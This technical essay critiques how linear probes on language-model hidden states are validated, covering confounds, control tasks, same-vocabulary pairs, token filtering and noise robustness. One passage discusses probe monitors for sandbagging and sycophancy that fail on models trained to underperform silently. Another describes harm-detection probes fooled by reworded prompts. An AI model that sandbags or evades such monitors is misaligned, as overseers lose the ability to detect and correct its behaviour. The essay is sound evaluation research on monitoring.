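Refits of a probe can agree perfectly and still all read the wrong feature. Suppose that 95% of the harmful requests in a dataset are questions and 95% of the harmless ones are commands. A probe that only detects questions scores 95%, even on held-out examples, because they come from the same source. Its accuracy drops to 50% on a test set where both classes contain as many questions as commands, and to 5% on one where the original pattern is reversed. Being a question is a confound here, a feature that correlates with the concept in the training data and that a probe can read instead.

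### How a correlated feature gets into the weights

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe trained to have the widest possible margin can use a confound even when the concept alone is enough for perfect accuracy.

A toy case shows how a probe can use a confound even when the concept alone separates the training data. Let the first coordinate of a hidden state carry the concept and the second a confound. The positive training examples lie at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative ones at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The weights (1, 0) use only the concept and classify every example correctly, with the nearest points 1 unit from the boundary. The weights (1, 1) also classify every example correctly, but their nearest points are √2, or about 1.41, units away. No other direction gives a larger distance, so training settles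 on (1, 1) and half the weight goes to the confound. This happens even though the confound disagrees with the label at (3, −1) and (−3, 1), because it agrees at the points closest to the concept-only boundary. A new positive example at (0.5, −1) then scores −0.5, so the probe misclassifies it, although the concept coordinate alone would have been enough to classify it correctly.

In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues gave each text two labels, one for a main task and one for the concept, both coded as +1 or −1. The correlation parameter κ is the share of examples on which the two labels agree:

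κ = Pr(y_task · y_concept > 0)

κ measures how closely the concept labels match the main-task labels, from 0.5 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). One main task was to decide whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of a negation word such as "never" or "nothing", which is common in contradictions. Kumar and colleagues trained the task classifier only on sentences without such words, so that training would not push its hidden states to encode negation. They then fitted linear probes for negation on datasets with different values of κ.

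At κ = 0.5 the probe's accuracy was about 50%, which is chance level, as expected when the hidden states don't contain the concept. The accuracy rose with κ, although the language model hadn't changed. The same happened with synthetic sentences, where the task was to spot number words and the concept was sentence length. A probe that reads only the task feature is right whenever the task and concept labels agree, which happens with probability κ. An accuracy of 90% at κ = 0.9 is therefore not evidence that the hidden states contain the concept, or that they don't, since a noisy reading of the concept could be equally accurate. In a further experiment the hidden states did contain the concept, and a probe read it with about 94.5% accuracy at κ = 0.5. Raising κ increased the accuracy further, so correlation can also make a real signal look stronger than it is.

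To measure how far a probe leans on the task feature, Kumar and colleagues look at the minority group, the examples on which the two labels disagree. Their spuriousness score is

ψ = |1 − Acc(minority) / Acc*(minority)|

where Acc is the accuracy of the probe under test and Acc* that of a clean probe, fitted on data in which the task label has only one value and so cannot help. If the clean probe gets 90% of the minority group right and the tested probe 36%, the score is 0.6. A probe that gets every minority example wrong scores 1. In all their settings the score rose with κ. On the synthetic text they could also edit a spurious feature directly and record how much a classifier's output moved, and for classifiers of the main task the two measures correlated at 0.83 and 0.95 under two levels of label noise. The absolute value has an odd effect, in that a probe that beats the clean one on the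 minority group also counts as spurious, so it is worth reporting the two accuracies next to the score.

A tilted direction also undermines attempts to erase a concept by projecting it out of the hidden states. When Kumar and colleagues applied this projection repeatedly with κ above 0.5, the accuracy of a contradiction classifier that had never used negation fell to chance.

### Control tasks and selectivity

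A probe can also do well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this using part-of-speech tagging. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, following the tags' usual frequencies, and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might be tagged as a past-tense verb in every sentence. These tags carry no grammatical information, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The table gives their results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

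| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe gains 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one, so its higher accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity, but smaller hidden layers and fewer training examples did. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher there, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read from it.

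To apply this idea to a truth probe, one could assign each city a random label and use it for every statement about that city. Shuffling the labels of individual statements is a weaker control. When no item repeats, a probe can't learn anything from random labels that helps it predict the labels of held-out data, so a probe for almost any readable feature will do better.

A probe can have high selectivity and still rely on a confound. For example, a probe trained to detect harmful requests might instead detect questions. Whether a prompt is a question is a simple property that a linear probe can read without memorising anything, so the probe could have excellent selectivity. Control tasks were designed to catch probes that are too powerful, but the usual problem with linear probes is that they pick up whatever separates the training classes, even if it is not the intended concept.

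### What a word count can already do

The dataset is worth testing before the probe. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained linear classifiers on the last token's hidden state to separate harmful from harmless prompts. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets. They then fitted a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the text of the prompts. It scores a prompt by adding up, for each word or short phrase, the logarithm of how much more common it is in harmful training prompts than in harmless ones. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and exceeded 95% for most pairs of datasets.

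So a probe could reach nearly the same accuracy on this data by reading vocabulary. A word-count baseline can't show whether the probe does this, because two classifiers can agree on every test example for different reasons. It does show that high accuracy on this data is weak evidence that the probe reads the concept. A more informative test compares the two on examples where the words suggest the wrong label.

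In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) compared probes with three text-only baselines. Before the model answers, their probes predict whether a user's query needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it asks for a change to an external system, such as a booking. On 920 ordinary test queries, probes on four models got all three predictions right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time, compared with 83.3% to 86.0% for the baselines. One baseline counted words and word pairs, one also counted word fragments, and one used the output of a separate sentence-encoding model.

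They also collected 220 queries whose wording suggests a wrong answer. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, and the user asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests a live inventory, but the answer is already in the query. On these queries, the probes got all three properties right 58% to 62% of the time, and the baselines did so 36% to 39% of the time. Guessing would give 12.5%.

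The probes therefore pick up information that the baselines don't, but misleading words still lowered their scores by more than 30 points. The effect varied by property, which a single average would have hidden. On queries designed to mislead about one property, Llama 3.1 8B's probes were right 97% of the time about changes to an external system, 73% about outside information and 67% about processing.

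### Pairs that share their wording

The cleanest way to rule out a confound is to hold it fixed while the concept changes. "Help the bank stop the thief" and "Help the thief stop the bank" contain the same words, so a classifier that uses only word counts gives both the same score and cannot do better than chance on such pairs. A feature can confound the probe only if it changes along with the concept in most pairs. The way the researcher builds the pairs determines what they control for. Abdelwahab and colleagues' ambition texts, for example, share their sentence structure, but their vocabulary can differ.

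To test what trained probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original data correctly classified these rewrites as harmless only 8% to 37% of the time. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites into a different form, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also wrongly flagged as harmful 40% to 80% of a separate set of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

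These results are damaging for the probes as trained, but they don't establish Wang and colleagues' broader claim that reliance on superficial patterns is inherent to probing. The harmless training examples came from general instruction datasets, so training did little to teach the classifier to tell a harmful "how to" question from a harmless one. Logistic regression and a small neural network failed on the rewrites about as badly as the original classifier, with 23% to 30% correct, which suggests the problem lies in the training data they shared. Wang and colleagues didn't test this by adding harmless rewrites to the training set and evaluating the refitted probe on new pairs. If that probe still failed, the problem might be in the hidden states themselves.

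Wang and colleagues also argue that the models do understand harm, because when asked directly, the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the harmful prompts and nearly all the harmless ones. But those prompts came from the original datasets, where classifiers based on word counts also do well. Asking the models about the rewrites would have been a fairer comparison.

*The Illusion of Intent* tests probes for malicious intent on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that share their vocabulary. It finds further weaknesses and proposes training probes on the contrast within such pairs. In a small pilot, this made the probes considerably more robust on same-vocabulary pairs. That is encouraging but expected, since the training and test pairs both control for vocabulary. Pairs that differ in tone or length might expose another confound.

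### When the label and the dataset coincide

For some concepts, researchers take each class from a different dataset, and no example breaks the link between the two. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, adopted this common design in order to expose its weakness. They gave Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, 750 problems in equal thirds:

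- LogiQA 2.0 supplied the deductive problems, which require applying rules to reach a necessary conclusion. Each has a passage and four answer options.
- ARC-Challenge supplied science questions with four options, which stood for induction, or generalising from observed patterns.
- αNLI supplied the abductive problems, in which the model picks the better of two explanations for a pair of observations.

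A linear probe on the last input token at layer 32 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy in cross-validation. The dataset labels are the same as the reasoning labels, so a probe trained to identify the dataset also reached 100%.

To remove the effects of format, Sahoo and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted each hidden state from the dataset of origin, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction from each hidden state and trained new probes on the remainder. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that format explains the entire separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning remains.

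The conclusion doesn't follow, because this regression would have brought the probe down to chance whatever it had been reading:

1. Dataset and reasoning type coincide exactly, so the regression's prediction for a problem is, nearly enough, the average hidden state of its reasoning type.
2. Subtracting that prediction leaves all three types with the same average.
3. Logistic regression that starts from zero weights can lower its loss only if the class averages differ. When they coincide, zero weights are already the best solution, and the probe guesses.

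Suppose one coordinate encoded the type of reasoning perfectly and independently of format, with the value 1 for deduction, 2 for induction and 3 for abduction. The subtraction would turn all of these values into 0. The drop to 33.5% would therefore occur whether the model represented reasoning types perfectly or not at all.

Sahoo and colleagues concede that the regression may remove real signal, and they suggest regressing out only the option count and response length. This is better, but removing the option count still removes part of the label, because only the abductive problems have two options. They also report that a classifier given only the option count reached 33.3% accuracy. This is puzzling, because the option count identifies every abductive problem, and guessing between the other two types would then give about 67%. Restricting the comparison to the two datasets with four options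 left the probe nearly perfect, but those datasets still differ in topic and style.

Their other evidence is also weak. They compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of each type, and the closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, somewhat above chance. Steering the model along the differences between the class averages was not clearly more effective than steering it in random directions. Neither result shows what the probe was reading at layer 32.

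In Kumar and colleagues' terms, this is a case of κ = 1. The minority group is empty, so there is no data for computing a spuriousness score, and no analysis of the same 750 hidden states can determine whether the probe reads reasoning or format. The study shows that the design cannot distinguish the two, which undermines any claim about reasoning types that rests on such a design.

A new dataset could settle whether the probe reads reasoning type or format if it had deductive, inductive and abductive problems in each of several formats, with every combination equally common. Format would then give no information about reasoning type, so regressing it out would not remove any of the signal for the label. The probe would be trained on some formats and tested on the others. If it still identified the reasoning type, format could not be the explanation. If it fell to chance while a probe for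 format did well on the same hidden states, that would be fair evidence against a linear readout of reasoning type that works across formats. Sahoo and colleagues call for benchmarks of this kind and for probing subtypes of reasoning within a single dataset. Some overlap between format and reasoning type may be impossible to remove, because an abductive problem has to ask for an explanation.

Choo and colleagues used a crossed design for half of their training data. Their three yes-or-no properties define eight classes of query. They wrote 210 families of queries in 25 subject areas, and each family contains one query of every class within the same scenario, so recognising the subject does not help a probe identify the class. The other half of the training data comes from existing benchmarks, where some classes are correlated with particular sources and styles.

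Crossing breaks the confounds that the researcher has thought of. To guard against the others, the researcher can also hold out whole construction types, meaning all the examples that share a template, a source dataset, or a writer, whether a person or a model. A random split puts sentences from the same template in both the training and test sets, so a quirk of the template helps the probe as much in testing as in training. Choo and colleagues kept each family on one side of the split. They tested on 400 queries from five of the 25 subject areas, which they had reserved for testing, and on 200 queries from benchmarks that the training set didn't use.

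The accuracies above pool 600 queries from new subject areas or benchmarks with 320 from familiar subject areas, so they don't show how well the probes did on the unfamiliar material alone. For the weakest probes, 92.5% accuracy on all 920 queries means 69 errors. Even if all of those errors fell among the 600 unfamiliar queries, accuracy there would still be 88.5%. If they all fell among the 200 benchmark queries, accuracy on those would be about 65%. GPT-5-mini also wrote the scenario queries for both training and testing, so a pattern in its writing that varies with the class could help the probe in both. Separate results for each held-out type are more useful than a pooled figure, since an average can hide poor accuracy on one type.

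### Deleting the telling text

Another check keeps the same examples but deletes the words that best predict the label. When *The Illusion of Intent* applied this check to intent probes on several language models, the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10.

A value that far below 0.5 means that the probe ranks the two classes in reverse, as in Jayabahu's experiment with allies and rivals, rather than at random. The hidden states of the stripped prompts therefore still separate the classes very well, but in the opposite direction to the one the probe learned.

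An AUROC below 0.5 on the stripped prompts doesn't fit the idea that the probes only count keywords. A keyword counter would give every stripped prompt the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5. To fall below 0.5, the probe must also respond to something that is now more common in the harmless prompts, such as intact grammar. Suppose its score is five times the number of alarming words minus the number of grammatical gaps. An intact malicious prompt with two alarming words scores 10, and a harmless one scores 0. Deleting the two words leaves two gaps, so the malicious prompt now scores −2. Deletion damages malicious prompts more because they contain most of the predictive words. A control would delete the same number of words at random from the harmless prompts. Replacing words with neutral ones of the same grammatical kind, instead of deleting them, would avoid most of the gaps.

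The large fall shows that the frozen probe depended on those words. Refitting the probe on the stripped prompts would show what else the hidden states contain, but the refitted probe could learn to detect the deletions if they are still uneven.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* applied a similar filter to probes that monitor models for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. The text often reveals these behaviours, because the system prompt contains instructions to produce them or the model mentions them while reasoning. Filtering out such tokens lowered the AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

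In a second test, the study trained models to show the behaviour without putting it into words. The probe's AUROC for bias was 0.58 on these models, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation. For sandbagging, it was 0.51, close to chance, compared with 0.89. A model trained to sandbag silently differs from a prompted one in both its weights and its text, so these comparisons change two things at once.

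A probe that relies on text revealing the sandbagging can still be useful, as long as that text will also be present in deployment. If a system prompt orders a model to underperform, that order is good evidence of sandbagging, and a monitor that ignored it would lose useful information. But relying on the text doesn't help when the model misbehaves and nothing in the text shows it, and those cases are the reason to look inside the model. Someone who only wants to catch prompted sandbagging can accept the unfiltered score of 0.89, although a filter that reads the text could also catch it without access to hidden states. For sandbagging that the text doesn't reveal, the relevant score is 0.51.

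We can test whether a probe reads the order to sandbag or the sandbagging itself by crossing the two, as before. The test set needs models that receive the order and ignore it, and models that sandbag without an order. A probe for the order will flag only the first group, and a probe for the behaviour will flag only the second.

The tester also has to say what the filter removes. Dropping the hidden states of the telling tokens but leaving the text in the model's input removes only some of the information, because attention has already carried information from those tokens into later ones. Deleting the text and running the model again prevents this. But if the text caused the behaviour, deleting it may also remove the behaviour, and then the old label is wrong.

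### A probe that ignores the instruction

Confounds usually cause false alarms, but they can also keep a probe's output from changing when the concept does. This happened with Bhardwaj and colleagues' robot probe, which barely reacted to a changed instruction. It would have passed several of the checks above. More flexible probes at the same layer predicted the true values far better than shuffled values, which is the usual sign that a feature is present. In ordinary demonstrations, though, the robot always does what the instruction asks, so the images alone show how far it has got, and no training example penalized the probe for ignoring the instruction.

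Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired this with counterfactual training, which adds examples that break the link. They ran the recorded images through the model again with a different object in the instruction and labelled the new hidden states as "no progress". Simply mixing these into the training data did not work. All the new examples had the same label, and the probe could accommodate them by shifting its overall level. So they trained on pairs instead, with a penalty of

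[m(t) + φ(z) − φ(z′)]²

whenever the bracket is positive, and zero otherwise. Here φ is the probe's output, which is high when much of the task remains, z is the hidden state under the original instruction, and z′ the one at the same moment under the changed instruction. The penalty vanishes once the changed instruction scores higher by at least m(t). That required gap grows from 0.5 at the start of a task, when the two situations look alike, to 2.5 at the end. A second term in the loss keeps the output tied to the actual progress labels.

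The new probe stayed near "no progress" under changed instructions and still followed progress under the original ones, but it explained only 33% of the variance on ordinary data, compared with 95% for the original probe. Part of this loss comes from having to read a later layer. The original probe read the first layer of the language part of the model, but none of the first five layers showed any sensitivity to the instruction under the new training. The labels are also crude, because "no progress" stands in for a quantity that nobody measured.

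The new training data also introduces a confound. Every example with a changed instruction is labeled "no progress", so the probe could be detecting a mismatch between the instruction and the images rather than progress on the instructed task. Separating the two would require recordings in which the instruction changes and the robot then makes progress on the new task.

The robot's behaviour makes it unclear whether the original probe was wrong. In a fruit-picking task, Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the instruction and let the model control the robot, which still reached for the original fruit in all 10 episodes. When they kept the instruction but swapped the positions of the fruits, the robot grasped the right one in only 3 of 18 episodes and otherwise mostly went to the old location. The original probe was wrong if the concept is progress on the task the robot was told to do. But the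 model's actions didn't follow the new instruction either, so the probe may have been correct not to change its output if the concept is progress on the task the robot is actually carrying out. The probe's accuracy on ordinary demonstrations is the same under either definition.

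## Adding noise to the hidden states

A probe that detects the intended concept may still do so by only a narrow margin. The easiest way to check is to add Gaussian noise to the stored hidden states of the test examples, which requires no new text and no further runs of the language model. The tester fits a probe on clean hidden states, freezes it, and scores the test examples with and without the noise. The noise in each coordinate is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Repeating the test with larger values of σ shows the noise level at which the probe stops working.

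Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, calls that level the critical noise of a layer, and calls the layer fragile if the level is low:

σ* = the smallest σ in {0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10} for which accuracy on h + ε is below 0.6

Here ε is the noise vector. If accuracy never drops below 0.6, the layer receives the maximum value of 10. Both classes are equally common, so 0.6 is ten percentage points above chance. The standard probe in these experiments uses the average of each sentence's hidden states to separate 240 morally loaded sentences from their neutral counterparts, such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Such a probe becomes very accurate early in a model's training, and Reblitz-Richardson wanted a measure that could still detect later changes.

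### What the sweep measures

For a frozen linear probe, the result of the test follows from the margins. Noise changes the score by w·ε. This is a weighted sum of independent normal numbers, so it is itself normal, with standard deviation σ‖w‖. Dividing by ‖w‖ turns scores into distances: the noise moves a hidden state towards or away from the boundary by a normal amount with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. An example with margin m therefore stays on the correct side with probability

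Φ(m/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table works this out for four examples.

| Margin | σ = 1 | σ = 3 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Mean accuracy | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

Accuracy first drops below 0.6 at σ = 10, so the critical noise on this grid is 10. On a continuous scale it would be about 7.3.

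The sweep is thus a summary of the margins, and anyone who has the margins can compute the whole curve without drawing any noise. Near the 0.6 threshold the summary is very simple. For small x, Φ(x) is close to 0.5 + 0.4x, so accuracy reaches 0.6 when σ is about four times the average margin (7.5 in the example). With equally many positive and negative examples, the average margin is half the distance between the class means, measured along w. This gives

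σ* ≈ 2·‖μ₊ − μ₋‖·cos θ

where θ is the angle between the probe direction and the difference of means.

So the critical noise depends on how the tester fitted the probe as well as on the latent space. In the earlier toy case, true and false statements lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and sentence length adds f·(1, 1). The difference of means has an average margin of 1 and a critical noise of about 4. On the same hidden states, the logistic direction (1, −1) has a margin of 0.71 for every statement and a critical noise of about 2.8. The five-level grid rounds each value up to the next level, so 4 becomes 10 and 2.8 becomes 3, which makes a gap of about 40% look more than threefold.

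The critical noise at a threshold of 0.6 also shows little about the examples that fail first. If all four examples in the table had their average margin of 1.875, the critical noise would be 7.4 instead of 7.3, but accuracy at σ = 1 would be 97% instead of 88%. Someone running a monitor would stop trusting it long before accuracy fell to 60%, so a threshold near the lowest acceptable accuracy is more useful.

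### Margin and redundancy

Reblitz-Richardson attributes high critical noise to redundancy as well as to wide margins. On this account, a model may encode a concept in many directions, so noise that destroys one copy leaves the others. By the derivation above, redundancy can raise the critical noise only by widening the margin.

Suppose 16 coordinates each hold a copy of the concept, +1 when it is present and −1 when it is absent. A probe that weights them equally has a margin of 16/√16 = 4. A second model stores the concept once, as +4 or −4 in a single coordinate, and its probe also has a margin of 4. The two arrangements differ only by a rotation of the latent space, and rotation does not change noise that is equally strong in every direction, so both probes have the same accuracy at every noise level. If a probe on the first model read only one of the 16 copies, its margin would be 1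 and the concept would appear fragile despite being highly redundant.

Deleting coordinates distinguishes the two cases. Setting one of the 16 copies to zero lowers the margin from 4 to 3.75, while setting the single coordinate to zero lowers it to 0. Reblitz-Richardson concedes that critical noise does not distinguish margin from redundancy. A later version of the paper adds a reanalysis that computes critical noise directly from the margins.

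### Random noise and the worst case

Random noise is far less likely to change a probe's answer than a targeted push of the same length, as the toy probe showed. Gaussian noise with σ = m, where m is the margin, has a length of about m√d. In 4,096 dimensions, that is 64 times the margin, but the answer still stays the same 84% of the time.

The factor depends on how many errors count as failure. In a worked example with 2,500 dimensions, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) allowed errors on up to 1% of noise draws and found that a linear classifier tolerated random noise at least 15 times as long as the worst-case push. The formula above roughly agrees. A 1% error rate needs σ = m/2.33, which makes the noise about √2,500/2.33, or 21, times as long as the margin.

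An attacker who can push a hidden state only within some of its dimensions is more effective than random noise but less effective than an attacker who can choose any direction. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, analysed this case for a randomly chosen k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. Only about √(k/d) of the probe direction's length lies within such a subspace, so the shortest successful push is about √(d/k) times the margin. With control over 41 of 4,096 dimensions, or 1%, an attacker needs a push of only about ten times the margin, so most of the protection that high dimensionality gives against random noise is gone. Neither this analysis nor the one for random noise predicts the effect of typing errors, because changes to a text don't move hidden states in random directions.

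### Noise that follows the data

Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. If the noise has a covariance matrix C instead of equal strength everywhere, the same derivation gives

Pr(correct) = Φ(m‖w‖/√(wᵀCw))

and C = σ²I, where I is the identity matrix, gives back Φ(m/σ). Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, proved the corresponding result for the ratio between random and worst-case robustness. For noise with total variance 1, the ratio is ‖w‖/√(wᵀCw), up to constants that depend on the tolerated error rate. It equals √d when the noise is equal in every direction and falls to 1 when all the noise lies along the probe direction.

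To make the noise follow the data, the tester sets C = s²Σ, where Σ is the covariance of the hidden states and s sets the strength of the noise. The denominator is then s times the standard deviation of the probe's score. Stretching or rotating the latent space doesn't change the result, provided the probe's weights change to match. Equal noise lacks this property because multiplying every hidden state by ten multiplies the margins and the critical noise by ten, without adding any information.

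Part of Σ comes from the difference between the two classes, so noise with this shape partly changes the concept itself. Noise shaped like S, the covariance within the classes, avoids this. But if the scores within each class are normal and each class mean lies r standard deviations from the boundary, clean accuracy is Φ(r) and accuracy under the noise is Φ(r/√(1 + s²)). Under these assumptions, every probe with 95% clean accuracy drops to 88% at s = 1, so testing with this noise adds nothing to a precise measurement of clean accuracy. The test is useful when a probe makes no mistakes on a small test set, because clean accuracy then can't distinguish a narrow margin from a wide one.

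### Whether a model would produce such states

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that adding a random vector to a hidden state almost surely gives a state that no prompt can produce. There are only countably many prompts, so the hidden states they can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. This standard is too strict for judging a noise test, because even a tiny rounding error would fail it. The test should instead be judged by how far the noisy states are from natural ones.

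Much of the grid is extreme by that measure. In OLMo-2 1B, which has 16 layers, the root-mean-square (RMS) size of a coordinate is about 0.13 in the early layers and about 1.0 in the late ones, so noise with σ = 10 is about 77 times as large as an early hidden state and ten times as large as a late one. Models break down at much lower noise levels when the noise is added while they run. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues added noise to the outputs of every layer for one sentence of a prompt, then asked a simple question, such as which of two sentences was about animals. Across eight models, the highest noise level at which accuracy stayed above 95% ranged from 0.004 to 0.27. These levels are not directly comparable with the probe grid, because the noise entered at every layer and accumulated. Even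 below these levels, the models could usually identify which of two sentences contained the noise. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that Gaussian noise in the activations led to repeated characters, code fragments or other degenerate text in 6 of 10 test cases.

Noise that is equally strong in every direction also doesn't match how real hidden states vary. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) compared random directions in this small model with directions drawn to match the covariance of real hidden states. At equal length, the matched directions changed the model's predictions more. Much of the equal noise therefore falls in directions to which the model is less sensitive.

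Making the hidden states unnatural doesn't affect the arithmetic of a frozen linear probe, because the probe ignores everything at right angles to w and applies the same weights to every state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for edits to a running network. Leaving the natural distribution is harmless if later computation ignores the change, but misleading if it activates pathways that are normally dormant. The probe has no such pathways. But its critical noise measures distance, and a large distance doesn't guarantee that the probe will withstand the particular shifts that real inputs cause.

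### Critical noise during the training of OLMo-2 1B

Reblitz-Richardson applied the test to 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, saved every 1,000 steps from step 0 to 36,000. For this experiment, the grid also included 30 and 100, and each result is an average over ten draws of noise.

| Training step | Mean accuracy | Mean critical noise | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.586 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
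| 4,000 | 0.942 | 18.3 | 8.6 | 30.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.946 | 18.4 | 3.0 | 44.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.948 | 10.6 | 2.6 | 22.0 |
| 36,000 | 0.953 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 10.0 |

Part of the early rise in critical noise is automatic. A probe with clean accuracy below 0.6 gets the lowest value on the grid, so critical noise has to rise as accuracy passes that threshold. The later changes looked more interesting, because mean critical noise fell by three quarters from step 4,000 while accuracy stayed at about 95%. Late layers also tolerated 14.7 times as much noise as early ones at step 10,000, and 7.1 times as much at step 36,000.

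Most of this came from the size of the hidden states, which grows about eightfold from the early to the late layers. The same σ therefore disturbs early hidden states much more, relative to their size. As a control, Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's hidden states to an RMS of 1, refitted the probes and repeated the sweep. The late-to-early ratio fell to about 2, with a range of 1.8 to 3.1, and at 8 of the 37 checkpoints critical noise no longer increased steadily from early to middle to late layers. The decline over training also vanished, with mean critical noise at 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000. Even the remaining factor of 2 may not reflect robustness, because rescaling equalises the size of the hidden states but not the shape of their covariance. Noise matched to each layer's covariance would be a better control, but Reblitz-Richardson did not test it.

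Repeating a measurement can't remove a confound of this kind, as a harder dataset shows. The sentences in each pair share a verb and differ in a milder word. For example, someone lies to her parents to protect her brother in one sentence and to humiliate him in the other. Over four random splits of these data, raw critical noise fell from 4.65 at step 7,000 to 2.46 at step 30,000, which met the criterion Reblitz-Richardson had set in advance for a real decline. But after rescaling, the values rose slightly.

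Reblitz-Richardson recommends rescaled values for comparisons between layers and raw values for comparisons within a layer, including a single layer at different checkpoints. But raw values aren't always safe for comparing checkpoints. The averages at steps 4,000 and 36,000 cover the same 16 layers, so differences between layers can't explain the fall from 18.3 to 4.7. Since rescaling removed the fall, the scale of the hidden states almost certainly changed during training too. Raw values are safe for comparing two concepts at one layer of one model, but the tester needs to check the scale when the weights differ.

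### Three fine-tuning corpora with equal accuracy

The best argument for measuring critical noise is a comparison in which accuracy does not differ. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the step-1,000 checkpoint separately on three corpora: fables and fairy tales, repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and non-moral prose by Darwin. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

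| Fine-tuning corpus | Best layer's accuracy | Mean critical noise | Fragile layers (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral statements | 0.750 | 5.63 | 10 |
| Darwin | 0.750 | 6.94 | 7 |
| Fables and fairy tales | 0.740 | 7.38 | 6 |

Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model memorised the templates of the moral statements, leaving features with narrow margins in many layers.

These averages amount to a count of the layers in which accuracy fell below 0.6 at σ = 3. This experiment used the original grid, which has a ceiling of 10. If every fragile layer scores 3 and every other layer scores 10, then ten, seven and six fragile layers give averages of 5.625, 6.9375 and 7.375, which match the published values exactly. One layer accounts for the whole difference between the averages for Darwin and the fables. Layers that scored 10 may have had a true critical noise of 4 or of 400.

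The count is also sensitive to chance. Holding out a fifth of the 240 pairs leaves 96 test sentences, so an accuracy near 0.6 has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, enough to move a layer across the threshold. The equal accuracies are for each model's best layer, whereas critical noise is averaged over all 16 layers. If the models' weaker layers differed in clean accuracy, the noise test would partly measure that difference.

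The later reanalysis calculates critical noise exactly from the margins instead of using the grid. Raw critical noise was 2.90 for the moral statements and 4.11 and 4.63 for the other two corpora. The first model's hidden states were also about 10% smaller, and dividing critical noise by the scale of the hidden states gave 1.37, 1.75 and 1.87, respectively. The order stayed the same, but the 95% confidence interval for the rescaled difference of 0.44 between fables and moral statements barely excluded zero, running from 0.01 to 0.91.

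Reblitz-Richardson says that rescaling removed about two thirds of the gap. That figure compares differences in different units, since dividing by an RMS above 2 more than halves any difference. In relative terms, the other two models tolerated 42% and 60% more noise before rescaling, and 28% and 36% more after it, so rescaling removed roughly a third to two fifths of the advantage. These results are reasonable evidence that margins can differ even when peak accuracy is equal. The evidence that moral statements in particular cause fragility is weak, because there was only one fine-tuning run per corpus.

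### Adding noise to a running model

Other tests add noise to the hidden states while the model runs and measure its output. *Walking Noise* (2022) adds noise to one layer at a time to find how much each can tolerate. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) measures this tolerance by the midpoint noise level, which it uses to locate the region where task accuracy collapses. *APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) defines an escape noise for each input, the smallest noise at which the model gives its usual answer in no more than half of the runs. In the paper's image classifiers, escape noise fell as the share of randomly labelled training images rose. For safety training in language models, *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the likelihood of the original response under such perturbations and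 finds that the most vulnerable layer changes, even after training meant to improve robustness.

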